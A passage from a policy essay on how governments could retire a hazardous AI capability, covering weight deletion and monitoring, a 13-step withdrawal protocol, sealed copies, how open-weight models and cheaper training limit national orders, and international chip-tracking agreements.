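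At month 12 of the specimen roadmap, the assessor can confirm only that the developer deleted the copies on its list. That is enough to lift routine duties, such as guarding the old weights, but not to stop monitoring the developer. Barnett would require monitoring of any developer that had trained a catastrophically dangerous model, and warns that someone might have copied the weights before monitoring began. He concludes that preventing anyone from training such a model is far easier than containing it afterwards.

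### The people who relied on it

People who built their work around the capability need notice before it is retired. A long warning could also help attackers, so the developer can block unvetted users at once and give vetted users a later cutoff date and help moving to a substitute. The notice should list which functions will stop and which will continue, and give a contact in case something essential fails.

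Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol for withdrawing an AI system. It starts with a signed decision that records why the system is being withdrawn. The organisation then freezes the evidence, including the system's logs, its outputs and the actions people took because of those outputs. In later steps, it checks whether the system's judgments remain in other records, whether staff can still do the work without the system, and whether people the system harmed can seek redress. A named officer takes responsibility for any remaining risk, and the organisation publishes a notice where appropriate.

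In the Dutch childcare benefits case, the tax agency's algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. More than 1,600 children were taken from their homes as an indirect result of the financial and administrative damage to their families, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Switching off the algorithm did not undo the harm to these families. A retirement order for a system that makes decisions about people should therefore allow appeals against its earlier decisions to continue after the system closes.

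Retiring a hazardous capability can leave repairs unfinished and dangerous material in storage. If a hospital used a model to look for flaws in its network, someone has to finish the repairs and check the ones the model wrote. The developer should report any unfixed flaws to the software's maintainers. It should also find stored attack code or dangerous designs, keep what investigators need in a secure archive, and delete the rest.

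Frimpong admits that organisations have little reason to document their own failures. He therefore expects the protocol to work mainly when a regulator or large customer requires it and honest reporting has some legal protection, as it does in aviation. That protection should not cover hiding a copy of the weights. Nobody has tested the full protocol, and a small developer would struggle with all 13 steps, so a government could start with the records, the named officer and the redress channel.

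### Whether to keep a sealed copy

Some people will want to preserve one copy of the model. A court may need it to decide an appeal. If an attack occurs later, investigators could check whether the model could have written the code. Researchers could use it to test whether a removal technique works, and the developer would need it if officials turned out to be wrong about the hazard.

However, a sealed copy could be stolen, and a government that holds one may be tempted to use it. Other countries would also find it harder to believe a promise that the capability is gone. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the copy, keep it offline, and split the key between two organisations that must both agree to each use. The order should set an expiry date and require a public record of every opening, with secret details left out. Destroying the key then makes the copy unreadable and is easier to witness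 than wiping many drives, although it does nothing about unencrypted copies elsewhere.

For a skill such as evading gene-synthesis checks, I would keep the copy only until the reviews and appeals end, because the test results and records should be enough to answer most later questions. The case for keeping a copy longer is stronger for software attack skills, since defenders may need to learn which vulnerabilities the model could find.

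### What a national order cannot reach

Even if a developer deletes every copy it holds, any published copies will remain, as will any held by foreign companies or governments that have no duty to obey the order. Other developers may also build the same capability.

Open-weight models catch up with the best closed models quickly. In recent measurements they trail by about four months overall, and two leading Chinese models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put the lag at six to twelve months. These figures come from tests, so a particular skill may spread faster or slower.

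Training also gets cheaper. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a model with a hazardous skill costs $100 million today and the price of computation stays the same. After two years, it would cost about $11 million at the slow rate, which many companies could afford, and about $28,000 at the fast rate, which many individuals could afford.

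An order at home therefore mostly buys time. A rough estimate is

months bought = lag of open-weight models − months between the capability's first appearance and the order taking effect.

| When the order takes effect | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month after the capability appears | 3 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| 3 months after | 1 month | 4 months | 9 months |
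| 6 months after | None | 1 month | 6 months |

The table assumes that attackers switch as soon as an open-weight model catches up. Some would not, because a downloaded model takes more effort to run than a commercial service. The order might also lengthen the lag by stopping rivals from training on the retired model's answers. But if a government spent six months persuading developers before it restricted anything, the four-month lag could already be over. This is another reason for the specimen roadmap to block public use at month 3, before removal at month 6, and for an urgent case to move faster.

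### Using the months

The time an order gains is valuable only if defenders use it. Suppose that under an order on software attack skills, vetted defenders use the model to find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and they have 12 weeks before an open-weight model can find the same flaws. If maintainers can repair 60 a week, they will have fixed 720 by then, leaving 280 that attackers could exploit. If the government pays for enough help to double that rate, maintainers will finish in a little over eight weeks and have more than three weeks to get users to install the updates.

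Officials should prepare the repair work before they issue the order. In the first week, vetted defenders need access to the model and maintainers need the first reports. Repairs should start with software that hospitals, power companies and other essential services use, because these organisations are often slow to install updates. Before the period ends, testers should try the newest open-weight models against the repaired software. A delay in those models' progress would give defenders more time, but officials should not count on it.

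Gene-synthesis companies could use the months gained by retiring models to improve their checks until they catch the dangerous DNA designs those models produced. A foreign model with the same skill would then be less dangerous. A company that does not check its orders could still make the DNA, so the government would also need to make checks compulsory at home and seek the same rule abroad.

### What an agreement between states would add

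Agreement with other governments could lengthen the period. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up, unless the two countries enforced it globally.

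The proposal is much broader than retiring one capability, because it aims to stop anyone from building AI far more intelligent than humans. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Several existing models already exceed the 10^24 limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times that much computation.

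Members would track AI chips from the factory and keep any group equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Members would also restrict research that made training more efficient, since such research would let developers do more while staying below the limit.

The agreement would help a retirement order most by letting governments see large training runs in other countries. A government could then be more confident that a foreign rival was not rebuilding what its own developers had given up. The agreement would help less with model weights that already exist, because a copy may run on a few chips and so escape monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would mean giving up useful capabilities and the American lead in AI, exposing sensitive information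 to inspectors, and creating some risk of authoritarian control.

A narrower agreement might be easier to reach. Governments could adopt the same test for one capability, promise to prohibit publication of any model that passes it, and warn one another when somebody steals such a model. They could also add trade limits like those of the Montreal Protocol. China's participation would matter most, because leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Some governments would probably still object to giving up a capability that another country's intelligence service might secretly keep.

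Talks between the United States and China are at a much earlier stage. Axios reported that in September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. Either government could use the channel to warn the other about stolen weights or an agent that had broken into foreign systems. The channel does not let either side check what the other has deleted. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

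### Whether restraint is still feasible

Barnett thinks governments can still preserve the option of restraining AI, but may soon lose it. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the best chips. That makes chips much easier to track than model weights. However, smuggling, wider ownership and training methods that link distant machines make tracking harder. He sees no clear point of no return, so he wants governments to act before they are sure they need to.

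The estimates he uses leave much room for disagreement. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today, and a hidden group of 16 chips can perform about 2 × 10^23 in a year. The group could train the model within a year once the computation needed had fallen by a factor of about 500. That would take between five and six years if the requirement fell 3-fold each year, and about a year and a half if it fell 60-fold. An agreement that took two years to negotiate would be useful in the first case and probably too late in the second, unless it also slowed research.

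Whether governments will cooperate is at least as uncertain. Barnett and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, wrote the proposed agreement. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. This shows that rivals can agree to inspections, but missiles were easier to count than copies of a file, and neither country expected to earn much money from them. Someone who doubts that governments will ever cooperate could reasonably put most of the money into repairing software and screening DNA orders instead.

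The dispute is therefore partly about which goal a government has in mind. Permanently retiring software attack skills worldwide already looks unrealistic, because so many people want them and training keeps getting cheaper. Delaying their spread by several months still looks feasible if governments act early and defenders are ready. Retiring a rare biological skill with few lawful uses has better prospects, especially if countries also restrict the data needed to learn it.

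Some of Barnett's recommendations make sense under either view. Governments could record where large groups of chips are, require developers to report dangerous capabilities and incidents, and protect employees who disclose hidden work. These measures would help inspectors enforce a domestic order even if no international agreement followed. Smaller developers would face some extra costs, and companies might fear leaks of commercial secrets, so the reporting should start with the largest developers and data centres.
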